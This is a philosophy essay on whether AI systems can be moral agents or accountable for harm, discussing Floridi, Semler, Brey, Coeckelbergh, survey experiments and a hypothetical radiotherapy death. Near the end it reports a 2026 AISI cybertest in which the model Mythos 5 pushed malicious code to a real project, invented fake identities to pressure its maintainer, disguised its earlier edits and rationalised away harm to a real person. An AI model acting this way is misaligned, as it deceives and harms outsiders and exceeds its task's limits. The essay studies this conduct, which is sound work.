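Semler admits that the rival account also involves some revision, and calls the thesis's analysis of moral agency "primarily accommodating" but with "revisionary aspects". Semler also allows that some functionalist accounts of machines could count as revisionary, because they play down what mental states feel like. Defenders of these accounts still require capacities that people associate with moral agency, such as mental states that represent the world, and argue that machines could have them. Floridi and Sanders instead supply an entirely new set of criteria.

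That is a large difference of degree. Semler adds that the revisions in the thesis come from a wish to clarify moral agency, not from a wish to bring AI systems into it. This should carry little weight. A proposal can be good even if its author had a motive for making it, and Floridi, who wants to make sense of dogs, companies and whole networks as well as software, could also say that he wished to clarify moral agency.

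How revisionary an account is also depends on the tradition one starts from. Semler identifies three main ones. Kant's followers emphasize reason, Hume's emotion, and Aristotle's character and practical skill. For a Kantian who ties moral agency to reason alone, counting an unconscious robot that reasons well about right and wrong as a moral agent would be a modest extension of the concept. For a follower of Hume, it would be nearly as drastic as Floridi's filter, because the robot has no feelings to move it. Véliz, who invokes Hume, could reasonably call Semler a revisionist.

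Floridi appeals to history to support his view. He says that the Greeks found it reasonable to think that the source of an evil might be something other than a person or group of people, and that people still hold some animals to account and kill them if they do harm. He may be right, but these practices are doubtful precedents for his position. People who seriously blamed animals or statues probably either credited them with something like a will or wanted to remove a ritual pollution, neither of which is mindless morality. And an owner who has a dangerous dog put down today usually thinks of it as protecting the neighbours.

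### What people say when a robot does harm

If the dispute is partly about what people already mean, experiments are relevant. Arkin's survey suggests that people are more willing than most philosophers to blame machines, and two experiments examine why more closely.

Peter Kahn and colleagues, in *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. At the end, Robovie misjudged the student's performance in a game, which cost the student a $20 prize. In interviews of about 50 minutes afterwards, 65 percent attributed some moral accountability to the robot. They held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine. Many also spoke of Robovie as having thoughts, feelings or a social life.

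Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested the connection between blame and mind in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021). Each of their 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertilizer, and the system's sophistication varied between participants. People were willing to blame the system, and how much they blamed it depended strongly on whether they thought it had been reckless, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk. This in turn depended on how capable a thinker they took it to be.

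Neither result gives Floridi and Sanders much support. In the 2021 experiment, people blamed the machine to the extent that they credited it with knowledge, as one would expect them to do with a human being. They seem to have kept a fairly strict standard and readily judged that the machine met it. In Haksar's terms, they disagree with Himma about the facts, not the standard. That gives critics of machine agency some support, but the finding that ordinary people see nothing absurd in blaming a robot does not. Anyone who says the established concept plainly excludes machines has to explain why so many people apply its vocabulary to them.

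These findings have several possible explanations. People blame the weather for a spoiled holiday without supposing that it did wrong, and a questionnaire about how much blame a system deserves may collect some answers of this kind. Robovie's face and voice may have influenced the participants, and students who had just lost $20 may have been too annoyed to draw careful conceptual distinctions. None of the participants had to say whether the machine was a moral agent, since few people use the term. The studies are also small, and both date from before chatbots were in everyday use, so attitudes may have shifted.

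Even a perfect survey would show only what people think. Floridi makes a similar point in reply to critics who say that hardly anyone values "informational entities" for their own sake. He says that what people normally value is a matter of sociology, not ethics, and that many people in history have failed to value other human beings. This is a fair reply, but it also means that defenders of a proposed concept cannot support it by showing that people shout at robots, just as critics cannot refute it by showing that people do not use it. Whether a proposal departs from the existing concept, however, is a question about usage, and the experiments are better evidence of usage than philosophers' intuitions.

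Kneer and Stuart's experiment also gives a reason to care which concept people adopt. Their results suggested that participants shifted more blame from the human user to the AI system when the system was more sophisticated. If philosophers persuade the public that a learning program is a moral agent in a sense that involves no blame, some people will probably still take "moral agent" to imply blame, and they will blame the user less than the philosophers intended.

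## Whether accountability can be separated from responsibility

Floridi accepts that it would be ridiculous to blame a program, but holds that a program can still be accountable for a death, meaning that it is the source of something morally bad. His case depends on separating accountability from responsibility, because if only things open to blame can be moral agents, no program he describes is one. But accountability must also be more than causing harm for the inclusive concept to be worth having. Otherwise floods are accountable too, and calling a program a moral agent means only that it is dangerous and can learn.

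### Acting before anyone is to blame

People often correct or contain people and things they do not blame. After a crash, an aviation authority may ground every aircraft of the same type long before investigators know whether anyone was at fault. A teacher separates two small children who hurt each other whenever they sit together, without working out who started it. In both cases people judge that something has gone wrong and act to correct it, and it would be foolish to wait until they knew who was to blame.

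When software fails, an inquiry that must find a guilty individual before it recommends anything may take years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people and technical components share tasks and affect one another, which makes it harder to identify who or what is responsible for a failure. Floridi adds that the final code depends heavily on requirements documents and on the people who test it, that others maintain it long after its first release, and that some programs are generated by other programs. An inquiry that seeks a guilty individual may also do harm, because an engineer who expects to lose their job has a reason to keep quiet about a strange test result.

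Sometimes nobody may be responsible, though how often depends on what we think responsibility requires. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) formally defines an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. There is a *responsibility gap* when the agents break a rule and none of them had such a strategy. In the paper's example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the outcome is bad unless both choose 0. Neither agent can prevent a bad outcome alone, so the combinations (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) all fall in the gap.

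Now suppose the agents are two workers in a fuel store, and choosing 1 means lighting a match. One lights a match, the other does not, and the store burns down. By the definition nobody is responsible, because the worker who lit the match could not have stopped the other from lighting one. But almost everyone would blame the worker who lit the match. A gap in this formal sense therefore doesn't show that nobody is to blame, and Floridi needs cases in which every contribution is innocent.

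### Responsibility without fault

The later *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi 2016) considers such cases, in which harm arises from actions that are each morally neutral, as when many people make modest use of a shared resource and together exhaust it. Floridi calls the result a *distributed moral action*. He thinks traditional ethics handles it badly because it starts from what people intend. If Alice means to do *a* and Bob means to do *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*. If we judge only intentions, we will therefore find nobody to blame for *C*.

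Floridi proposes starting with whatever suffers the harm. He pictures a system with four states, one bad, two neutral and one good. Actions move it between states, as coins and buttons do with a vending machine. An observer can see that the system is in the bad state without knowing who moved it there or why.

Floridi borrows the next step from neural networks. Signals pass forward through a network to produce an output, and when the output is wrong, a correction passes backward to the connections that produced it. Similarly, Floridi says, we should trace a bad result to the whole group of agents that caused it and make each of them "prima facie equally and maximally responsible". We then adjust the group's behaviour through laws, codes of conduct and incentives, and repeat the process until the result is satisfactory. An agent is excused if it shows that it played no part. The inspiration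 is strict liability, the legal rule that makes the operator of a nuclear plant, for instance, liable for damage without proof of carelessness. Everyone should know the rule in advance, so that they are careful about what they join.

Two rulings of the Dutch Supreme Court illustrate the idea. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side. In 1948 the court held that when a third joins them, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily put things right. In a 1931 case, a fourth ship had tied up beside three others on a river where three could moor alongside one another. The court held only the fourth responsible, because it would have been much harder for the others to put things right.

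Floridi takes the contrast as a reminder to use judgement when spreading responsibility, but it also counts against basing responsibility on causation. The first three ships helped cause the violation as much as the first two cyclists did, since the fourth ship would have broken no rule by mooring alone. The court treated the ships differently because of what their crews could easily have done, and control is one of the traditional conditions for responsibility. Floridi comes close to accepting this when he suggests making responsibility proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the result. His example is two cyclists who are chained together and on their way to a locksmith when a third rides up. With that amendment, his proposal still includes control as a condition, though not intention.

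The article is also hard to reconcile with Floridi's 2013 book. In the book, an agent is accountable for an evil if it is the source of it, but can be blamed only if it also has the right intentional states. In the article, being a source makes an agent "morally answerable (blameable/praisable)", whatever it intended. The agent need only be able to regulate its own actions, interact and learn, and Floridi says that some artificial agents can. Read literally, this would let us blame an email filter, which Floridi calls ridiculous in the book. Taddeo and Floridi also tie responsibility to agency, which the book had separated, in a 2018 sentence quoted in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*: "With distributed agency comes distributed responsibility."

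Floridi could answer that he has changed what blame is for. He writes that the scheme is meant to prevent evil and encourage good, not to punish agents whose actions turned out badly. But this kind of prevention depends on the agents knowing the rules. Two cyclists who know the rule will tell a third to drop back, whereas a filter knows no rules, so its owners have to change its settings or its data. Strict liability, the legal model, has the same limit. Floridi observes that it often covers damage by animals, and that the law places it on their keepers. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner pays, and the court does not need to decide whether the dog is a moral agent.

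Faultless responsibility is therefore a promising way of dividing duties among people, although Floridi admits that it can be unfair and can make people too cautious. For example, prudent cyclists may stop riding in pairs while reckless ones carry on. But faultless responsibility doesn't help to show that a machine can be accountable in some sense of its own.

### Rivers, immune systems and scapegoats

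Engineers can quarantine a harmful program, just as they can raise a river's banks, without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

Floridi can reply that programs differ from rivers because they learn. Engineers can correct a learning program by giving it new examples, and they have to keep monitoring it afterwards. This difference is real, but it is a difference between kinds of cause. A person's immune system also acts on its surroundings, changes state without an outside stimulus, and learns from infections how to respond to later ones. Sometimes it attacks the joints and causes arthritis, so by Floridi's criteria it seems to be a moral agent. Yet doctors who suppress it and monitor the patient would gain nothing by adding that it is accountable for the pain.

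Critics think the label is harmful as well as useless, because it draws attention away from people. *Un-making artificial moral agents* (Johnson and Miller, 2008) responds directly to Floridi and Sanders, arguing that we should think of computer systems as tied to the humans who create and use them. Johnson had earlier refused to separate a program from its designer and user, and Arkin's complaint about military robots comes from the same worry.

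*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes four barriers to accountability: the many hands that make a system, treating errors as mere "bugs", ownership without liability, and "scapegoating computers". Scapegoating means attributing moral agency to something that is not a moral cause, which hides the people who ought to answer. Suppose a bank clerk tells a customer that the computer has refused her loan. The statement is true, but it ends the conversation when she should be asking who chose the lending rules. In this paper, accountability is a relationship in which people answer to one another, and a program that answers to nobody cannot take part in it.

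People seem ready to shift blame to machines, as Kneer and Stuart's experiment suggested. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) predicts that this shifting of blame will become more common, and reports a fear that companies will exploit responsibility gaps.

Floridi holds that makers stay responsible, and Grodzinsky and colleagues agree that they do even when a program meets all his conditions. As a matter of logic they are right, because one party's accountability does not cancel another's responsibility.

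The answer fits less well with one advantage Floridi claims for the inclusive concept, that people can stop looking for a responsible individual when something evil happens. Presumably he means that they should look first and stop if they find nobody. But the machine met the conditions for accountability on the day it went into service, and would meet them whether its makers were careful or negligent. Its accountability is therefore no evidence about when the search should stop. A company with something to hide would want the search to stop early, and it usually knows the most about the code.

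A longer search for who is responsible need not delay repairs either, since a hospital can switch off a dangerous system on the first day and trace responsibility over the following months. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) provides a notation for diagramming how each person and institution contributed to a harm, and uses the deaths of seafarers as an example. The diagram is likely to show responsibility spread over many actors, and readers can then discuss whether those who had more control should carry more of it. In this framework, an actor is morally accountable only if the harm is attributable to it and it also fell short of a duty or an expected standard. This makes accountability more demanding than responsibility, the reverse of Floridi's view.

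Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, object from the opposite side, calling Floridi's retreat to accountability "a hasty surrender". They start from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's theory that a human mind can extend into external tools. If a mind is a system of interacting parts, they argue, perhaps all the parts could be artificial, and then a machine could be responsible in the full sense. They claim only that this is conceivable. Moving from extended human minds to fully artificial ones is a large step, because a notebook seems to be part of someone's mind only because that person consults it. If Pellegrino and Garasic are right, though, Floridi doesn't need to separate accountability from responsibility for such machines, because they would be open to blame like anyone else.

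### Three other vocabularies

Other philosophers have tried to achieve Floridi's aims without his concept of moral agency. Brey judges a concept by whether it highlights something important without hiding something else, and he thinks that calling machines moral agents does hide something. If a speed bump is in the wrong place, we can only move it, but we can argue with a traffic officer, who may see the point. Calling both moral agents makes that difference harder to notice.

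Brey instead proposes the term *moral factor* for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. Factors can be positive or negative relative to a principle, and intentional or accidental. If the principle is that cars should drive safely, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor and a pothole that happens to slow the traffic is an accidental one. Oil that someone spills on the road to cause crashes is an intentional negative factor. People are factors too, but only people bear responsibility, which a separate "individual ethics" deals with. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that could deliberate about right and wrong without being responsible.

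This vocabulary lets people identify a harmful machine, judge it and change it without implying that it did wrong. Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish machines that learn from other hazards. Like a patch of ice, a harmful habit that a program picks up from experience, against its makers' wishes, counts as an accidental negative factor.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, keeps agency and responsibility together but bases both on appearance. He argues that nobody can inspect another person's mind, so even in court we "have only appearance to go by". If a robot appears to have a will and a sense of right and wrong, we are justified in treating it as a *virtual* moral agent and holding it virtually responsible, to the degree that it appears so. Any blame would also be virtual, and the robot need only appear to suffer from it. Coeckelbergh doubts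 that such punishment would do much good. Until robots appear to be moral agents, he argues, we should blame users and designers, who must show that they are not responsible if they want to escape blame.

The proposal describes how people deal with one another and with their pets, and Coeckelbergh adds that some perceptions are more adequate than others. But he also stresses that designers give robots their "mask". A designer who makes a robot appear remorseful makes it a better candidate for blame, and stands to benefit from this.

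Semler comes nearest to Floridi, because on Semler's view *deontic* agents can act wrongly without deserving blame. One example is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who has a serious cognitive impairment, kills without meaning to, and knows to some extent that he has done wrong. But Semler requires deontic agents to be able to act intentionally and to have moral concepts, and Floridi rejects this minimum. A lion that kills a gazelle does neither right nor wrong, because it has no concept of wrongness. To be responsible, an agent must also respond to moral reasons and understand why they matter.

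The distinction between bad events and wrong acts gives accountability the content it was missing. A flood that kills people is bad, but when a deontic agent kills someone, the killing itself may be wrong. Semler uses this distinction to identify real responsibility gaps. If a bank puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe takes the money, only the manager has acted wrongly, and the manager is to blame, so there is no gap. If a government lets a child distribute welfare benefits and the child does it unfairly, there are two wrongs. The officials are to blame for appointing the child, but nobody is to blame for the unfair distribution, so there is a gap.

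### One death in four vocabularies

Suppose a hospital uses a radiotherapy system that sets doses and revises them as results come in. Like others in the industry, its makers gave it follow-up data for only the first three months after treatment, so injuries that took longer to appear never counted against a dose. The system gradually learned to give higher doses because they shrank tumours faster. To shorten the waiting list, a manager cut the physicists' checks from every dose to one in twenty. An operator then confirmed a dose for a patient, Frank, that looked normal on the screen. Frank died of radiation injuries fourteen months later.

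The four vocabularies classify the contributors as follows, with Floridi's two versions on separate lines.

| | The system | The makers, manager and operator |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability (2013) | Accountable, never to blame | Responsible for their own design, decisions and acts, unless excused |
| Faultless responsibility (2016) | Fully responsible by default | Fully responsible by default, less so if they could not easily have prevented the death |
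| Moral factors | Accidental negative factor | Factors too, and the only candidates for responsibility |
| Appearance | Not responsible unless it appears to be a moral agent | Responsible unless they show otherwise |
| Deontic and responsible agents | Neither | Responsible agents who may have acted wrongly |

The hospital can switch the system off at once, whichever view it accepts. Brey's vocabulary helps most with the longer repair because it directs investigators to everything that shaped the result, including the three-month limit, the reduced checks and the reassuring screen. The 2013 vocabulary directs them first to the system. If engineers retrained the system on the same kind of data, they would correct the accountable party without removing the cause of the error.

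Frank's daughter wants an explanation, and Coeckelbergh's rule gives her the clearest starting point because it requires the people involved to show why they are not responsible. Faultless responsibility gives all of them a reason to speak but does not determine who should speak first. It is the most promising of the four for compensation, since she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Floridi, however, keeps it distinct from legal liability.

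She may also ask whether anybody is to blame. The manager wanted a shorter waiting list and did not mean to hurt anyone, so the answer depends on whether the manager should have foreseen the danger and whether the makers should have known about late injuries. These are ordinary questions about negligence, but none of the vocabularies includes a theory of it, and Brey, at least, explicitly leaves such questions to individual ethics.

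The system could be given a warm voice and made to tell the daughter how sorry it is, with its doses unchanged. On Coeckelbergh's account it may now be virtually responsible, and the makers can point to it when she asks who should answer. In the other vocabularies, the voice is irrelevant, or at most one more influence on how people behave.

Suppose instead that the system has intentions and moral concepts. It knows that exposing patients to serious risks without telling them is wrong, and does it anyway to improve its results, but does not grasp why this matters. On Floridi's account, the only change is that people might now have to ask whether the system is responsible. Semler would say that the system itself wronged Frank, and that there may be nobody to blame for that wrong, even if the makers and the manager are to blame for others. This is accountability without responsibility, but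 in a machine with far greater mental capacities than Floridi requires.

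## How each account classifies present AI systems

How much the accounts differ in practice depends on the machine. An **email filter** learns from its owner's corrections which messages are junk. A **language model** produces text piece by piece using billions of numbers called weights. Its developers set these by training it on an enormous amount of writing, and they stay fixed during the single conversation considered here. An **agent built on a language model** runs such a model in a loop, with tools for browsing the web or running programs and notes that it can save and reread weeks later.

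Most of the philosophers in the table wrote before the last two systems existed, so the entries apply the philosophers' conditions rather than report their verdicts. Semler is an exception, having denied in a 2025 Oxford thesis that existing systems act intentionally or respond to moral reasons.

| Is it a moral agent? | Email filter | Language model in one conversation | Agent with tools and memory |
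|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, for someone who can't see its code | Yes, if the observer ignores the earlier conversation; no, if the observer sees the text and the weights | Yes, for most users; no, if the observer sees the notes and the weights |
| Sullins | No: it is autonomous, but we need not mention intentions or duties | Partly: it may seem to have intentions but usually has no role with duties | Partly, or fully if an apparent sense of duty drives what it does |
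| Himma, Véliz | No: it is not conscious | No, unless it is conscious (Himma) or can feel (Véliz) | The same |
| Johnson | No: it is a moral entity with no "intending to act" | The same | The same |
| Stahl | No: it has data but no understanding | Undecided: it might pass a conversational test, but may need emotions and a social upbringing | The same |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | No: engineers fixed its goal | No: training fixed its goals | No, unless it can give up the goals that training gave it |
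| Semler | No: it has no moral concepts | No: it does not act intentionally or respond to moral reasons | The same |
| List | No: it makes no moral judgements | Probably not: it states moral judgements but controls very little | Possibly, if its moral judgements control what it does |
| Gudmunsen | No: it does not respond to moral reasons | No: its developers built in its responses | The same |

The filter is the simplest case because everyone agrees on how it works, and every account except Floridi and Sanders's requires something it plainly lacks.

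### Whether a conversation changes the rules

A language model is clearly interactive. Its adaptability is harder to judge, but it has a better claim to autonomy than MENACE, the matchbox machine, which waits for its opponent before every move after its first. After one message, a language model may write several pages of reasoning before it answers, with each new part depending on what it has already written rather than on new input from the user.

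Suppose a clinic's receptionist asks a language model to mark patients' messages as urgent or routine. At first, when a patient writes "I feel dizzy", the model has a 20% chance of marking the message urgent. The receptionist then explains that all these patients take blood thinners and corrects several of the model's answers. An hour later, when another patient writes "I feel dizzy", the chance is 90%.

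An observer who records only each message and its label will see that the patient's message, *q*, now gets a different response. For this observer, P(urgent | *q*) has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, so the rule has changed and the model is adaptable.

Another observer also records the weights, *w*, and the whole text of the conversation so far, which is *t*₁ at the start and *t*₂ an hour later. The program always calculates its probabilities from these in the same way, so we can write the calculation as a single function *F*:

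F(*q*, *t*₁, *w*) = 0.2 and F(*q*, *t*₂, *w*) = 0.9.

*F* and *w* have not changed, only the text, which is part of the system's state. This observer therefore sees no change of rule, so on Floridi's account the model is not an agent at this level. The text corresponds to MENACE's beads, and the weights to the instructions its operator follows.

Unlike MENACE's opponent, who cannot see the beads, the receptionist can see the text and wrote much of it. She would probably say that the model is now taking the blood thinners into account, so something she can see explains the change. She would have to ignore the conversation to find the model adaptable in Floridi's sense. Floridi usually justifies leaving things out by saying that users cannot read the code, but that reason doesn't apply here because the part that changed is not in the code.

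Floridi's note about stored rules suggests the opposite conclusion. According to the note, a system may be adaptable when an observer can discern its rules in its state. If the receptionist types "from now on, treat dizziness as urgent", the conversation contains a rule in plain English. Floridi's account therefore supports both conclusions about the language model, as it does about the matchboxes.

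The corrected definition calls a system adaptable whenever experience changes how it responds. This keeps MENACE an agent with its boxes open and would also admit the language model. But it would admit a combination lock too, because the lock opens on the digit 7 only if the right digits came before it. To exclude the lock, we could require that a lesson carry over to cases nobody mentioned. The receptionist told the language model only about dizziness, so it would meet this requirement if it now also marked a nosebleed as urgent. An email filter meets it when one rejected advertisement makes it more likely to reject similar ones. MENACE barely meets it, because removing a bead from one box leaves all the others unchanged.

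The language model loses what it learns when the conversation ends. The agent can save a note about blood thinners and use it next month, which makes its adaptability much easier to notice. But for an observer who sees everything, a saved note is more text for the same function to work on, so lasting memory does not change the classification at that level of abstraction.

### Recent arguments about language models

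Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use Floridi and Sanders's three criteria to describe what they call basic agency, and deny that current AI systems have it. One reason they give is that language models rely on static data and cannot learn from experience in real time. This is true of the weights, but the clinic's model can adapt within a conversation, so they and someone who calls it adaptable may be describing it at different levels.

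Formosa and colleagues' other reason is that an agent must pursue aims of its own, which Floridi and Sanders do not require. On their view, a bacterium does this when it moves in ways that keep it alive, whereas an AI system optimizes objectives that engineers chose. But the bacterium did not choose its aim either, since its aim of survival came from evolution. Formosa and colleagues could answer that the bacterium has something to lose and the program does not. That difference is real, but an email filter would still meet the three criteria as Floridi and Sanders define them.

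Formosa and colleagues also compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because both have values that others imposed on them and lack the means to criticize those values. This is a better argument against the systems' autonomy than against their moral agency. If a man who grew up in a violent cult beats a stranger, most people would say he did wrong, though they might blame him less. Like Semler, Formosa and colleagues allow that a future machine could be a moral agent, at least to a limited extent, without being conscious.

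They also report that Floridi, in 2023, described language models such as ChatGPT as showing "agency without intelligence". They cite this in support of their own view, but Floridi attributes agency to the models, and they deny that the models have it. His description fits his earlier work, in which agency never required understanding, but it is harder to reconcile with the formal definition. For the model to count as an agent by the 2004 criteria, Floridi must describe it at a level where it is adaptable, and the receptionist's level does not seem to be one.

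Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible. The argument concerns models built on the transformer, the design that most language models share, and runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
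3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A thermometer that reads 22°C illustrates the second premise. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives the wrong reading is broken, not mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's sentences are similar. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random, which explains why the same question can get different answers but doesn't make the draw a decision.

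Keshet is right about that, as MENACE's beads suggest, but the random draw matters less than the title implies. Developers can remove the randomness by making the program always pick the most probable piece, and this doesn't make the model any more or less of an agent. If a model puts 99.9% of the probability on refusing a request, the interesting question is what made refusal so probable.

Keshet answers that training teaches the model only to predict the next piece of text, and that sampling plays no part in training. This is not true of many current models. *Black Box Deployed* notes that developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours those that score well. A model trained this way has learned from the results of its own output as well as from other people's sentences. That doesn't show that its words mean anything to it, but it weakens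 the claim that it merely reproduces patterns of language.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief if it plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful for it. But functionalists care about what happens between input and output, so they can accept this point and ask what internal states the model has.

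*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when researchers altered that representation. To someone like List or Gudmunsen, this looks like a simple version of a belief about the board. Freire and colleagues warn that a representation can match the world without amounting to understanding, and they find no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them.

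*Black Box Deployed* avoids the dispute by assuming that language models are not moral agents. Its author, Matthew Brophy, says that they "simulate" moral agency and asks whether their behaviour reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do. His ten criteria include sensitivity to context, openness to correction and giving reasons that people can assess. In Semler's terms this is a separatist account, which does not require a view of what moral agency is. Brophy illustrates the criteria with an imaginary self-driving bus, and offers ChatGPT-4o's reasoning about the bus's dilemmas as evidence that current models already do well. This evidence is reliable only to the extent that a model's answers about a dilemma predict its behaviour in one.

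### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a serious case in which that link was broken. It had asked agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took harmful or unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs in which AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

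In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it internet access and switched off some safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no solution within its limits.

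Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then examined how much the model's conduct depended on what it had been told. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it about the situation.

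After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task's limits. When the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with sixteen additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The answer to Sullins's second question, about apparent intentions, seems to be yes. We can hardly explain the fake identities without saying what they were for, and that explanation also predicts new cases. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 new simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. Its apparent intention was to complete the task, with harm to the maintainer as a means. A burglar who breaks a window only to get inside still intends to break it, so harm as a means should be enough for Sullins.

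On the third question, the model's answers sound as if it believed it had a duty to leave the maintainer alone. But Sullins requires that apparent belief to drive what the machine does, and here it did not. The behaviour can be explained as the pursuit of a goal, without any sense of duty. Sullins would therefore call Mythos 5 a moral agent at most "of a sort" in this test. The same model might get a yes on the third question as a caregiver, if it kept its patients' secrets when revealing them would have been useful.

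The experiment bears even more directly on responsiveness to moral reasons. The researchers kept the task the same and varied one morally relevant fact, whether a real person would be harmed. The model apparently detected this fact, since it could state it when asked, but its behavior did not change. The instruction not to attack had much more effect, stopping the attack in 22 of 25 runs. This suggests that the model was responding to the instruction rather than to the harm.

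One objection is that people also fail in this way. An accountant may sincerely say that fraud is wrong and then falsify the books, yet people still regard him as a moral agent. So inconsistency alone does not disqualify Mythos 5. It matters more whether the moral consideration would have made a difference in some circumstances, as it might have for the accountant if the victim had been a friend. The researchers found no point in up to sixteen steps where it made a difference to the model, though they tested only one kind of task. The result is good evidence that the model did not respond to moral reasons in that task, and weaker evidence that it cannot do so anywhere.

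Another objection is that Mythos 5 may have taken the maintainer to be part of the simulation, which would make its conduct closer to shooting a character in a video game. The model often described the maintainer as simulated, but its reasons were frequently bad. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, a pattern Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning".

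We would call this self-deception in a person, and might blame them for it. But self-deception normally involves wanting a conclusion to be true, and whether the model wants anything is part of the dispute. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that much of their evidence comes from the model's own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify. Anthropic nonetheless reached a similar conclusion in its own review. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real developers.

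Among the other models tested in the 100 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in 1%, and two models never did. When Opus 5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task, whereas Mythos 5's mostly mentioned practical obstacles. Opus 5 therefore seems more likely to be responsive to moral reasons. But Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their values, so they may have been responding to that suspicion instead.

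The incident supports Semler's claim that existing systems do not respond to moral reasons, at least for this model in this setting. But it makes it harder to defend Semler's claim that they do not act intentionally, because Semler holds that an intention consists mostly in having a plan, and Mythos 5 followed an elaborate plan for a long time. Semler could reply that a written plan is not yet a state that is about anything for the system. Johnson would point to the open internet connection, the disabled safeguards and the faulty prompt, and say that we cannot evaluate the agent apart from the people who made and tested it. These choices explain much of the agent's behavior, but AISI notes that in some runs it acted this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

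### Facts and concepts

New evidence could settle some of these disagreements but not others. Whether a model treats harm to a stranger as a reason is largely a factual question, and AISI's method of varying one fact at a time is a sensible way to test it. Whether an agent can give up a goal it acquired in training, which matters on Hakli and Mäkelä's account, is also largely factual. But whether a fixed function applied to changing text counts as changing its rules is not a factual question, because two people could know every weight and every word of the clinic's conversation and still disagree about it.

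Disagreements about belief are partly factual and partly conceptual. Keshet and a functionalist would still disagree about whether the Othello model has beliefs even if they accepted everything researchers have found about it, because Keshet requires the model's states to mean something to the model itself. More experiments of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

Consciousness is presumably a matter of fact, but there is no agreed test for it. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 25% for 2034. Those answers are about older systems, and they are only opinions. If a successor to Mythos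 5 left strangers alone in every scenario because they would otherwise be harmed, Semler would have much less reason to deny that it was a moral agent, but Himma would still want to know whether it was conscious.
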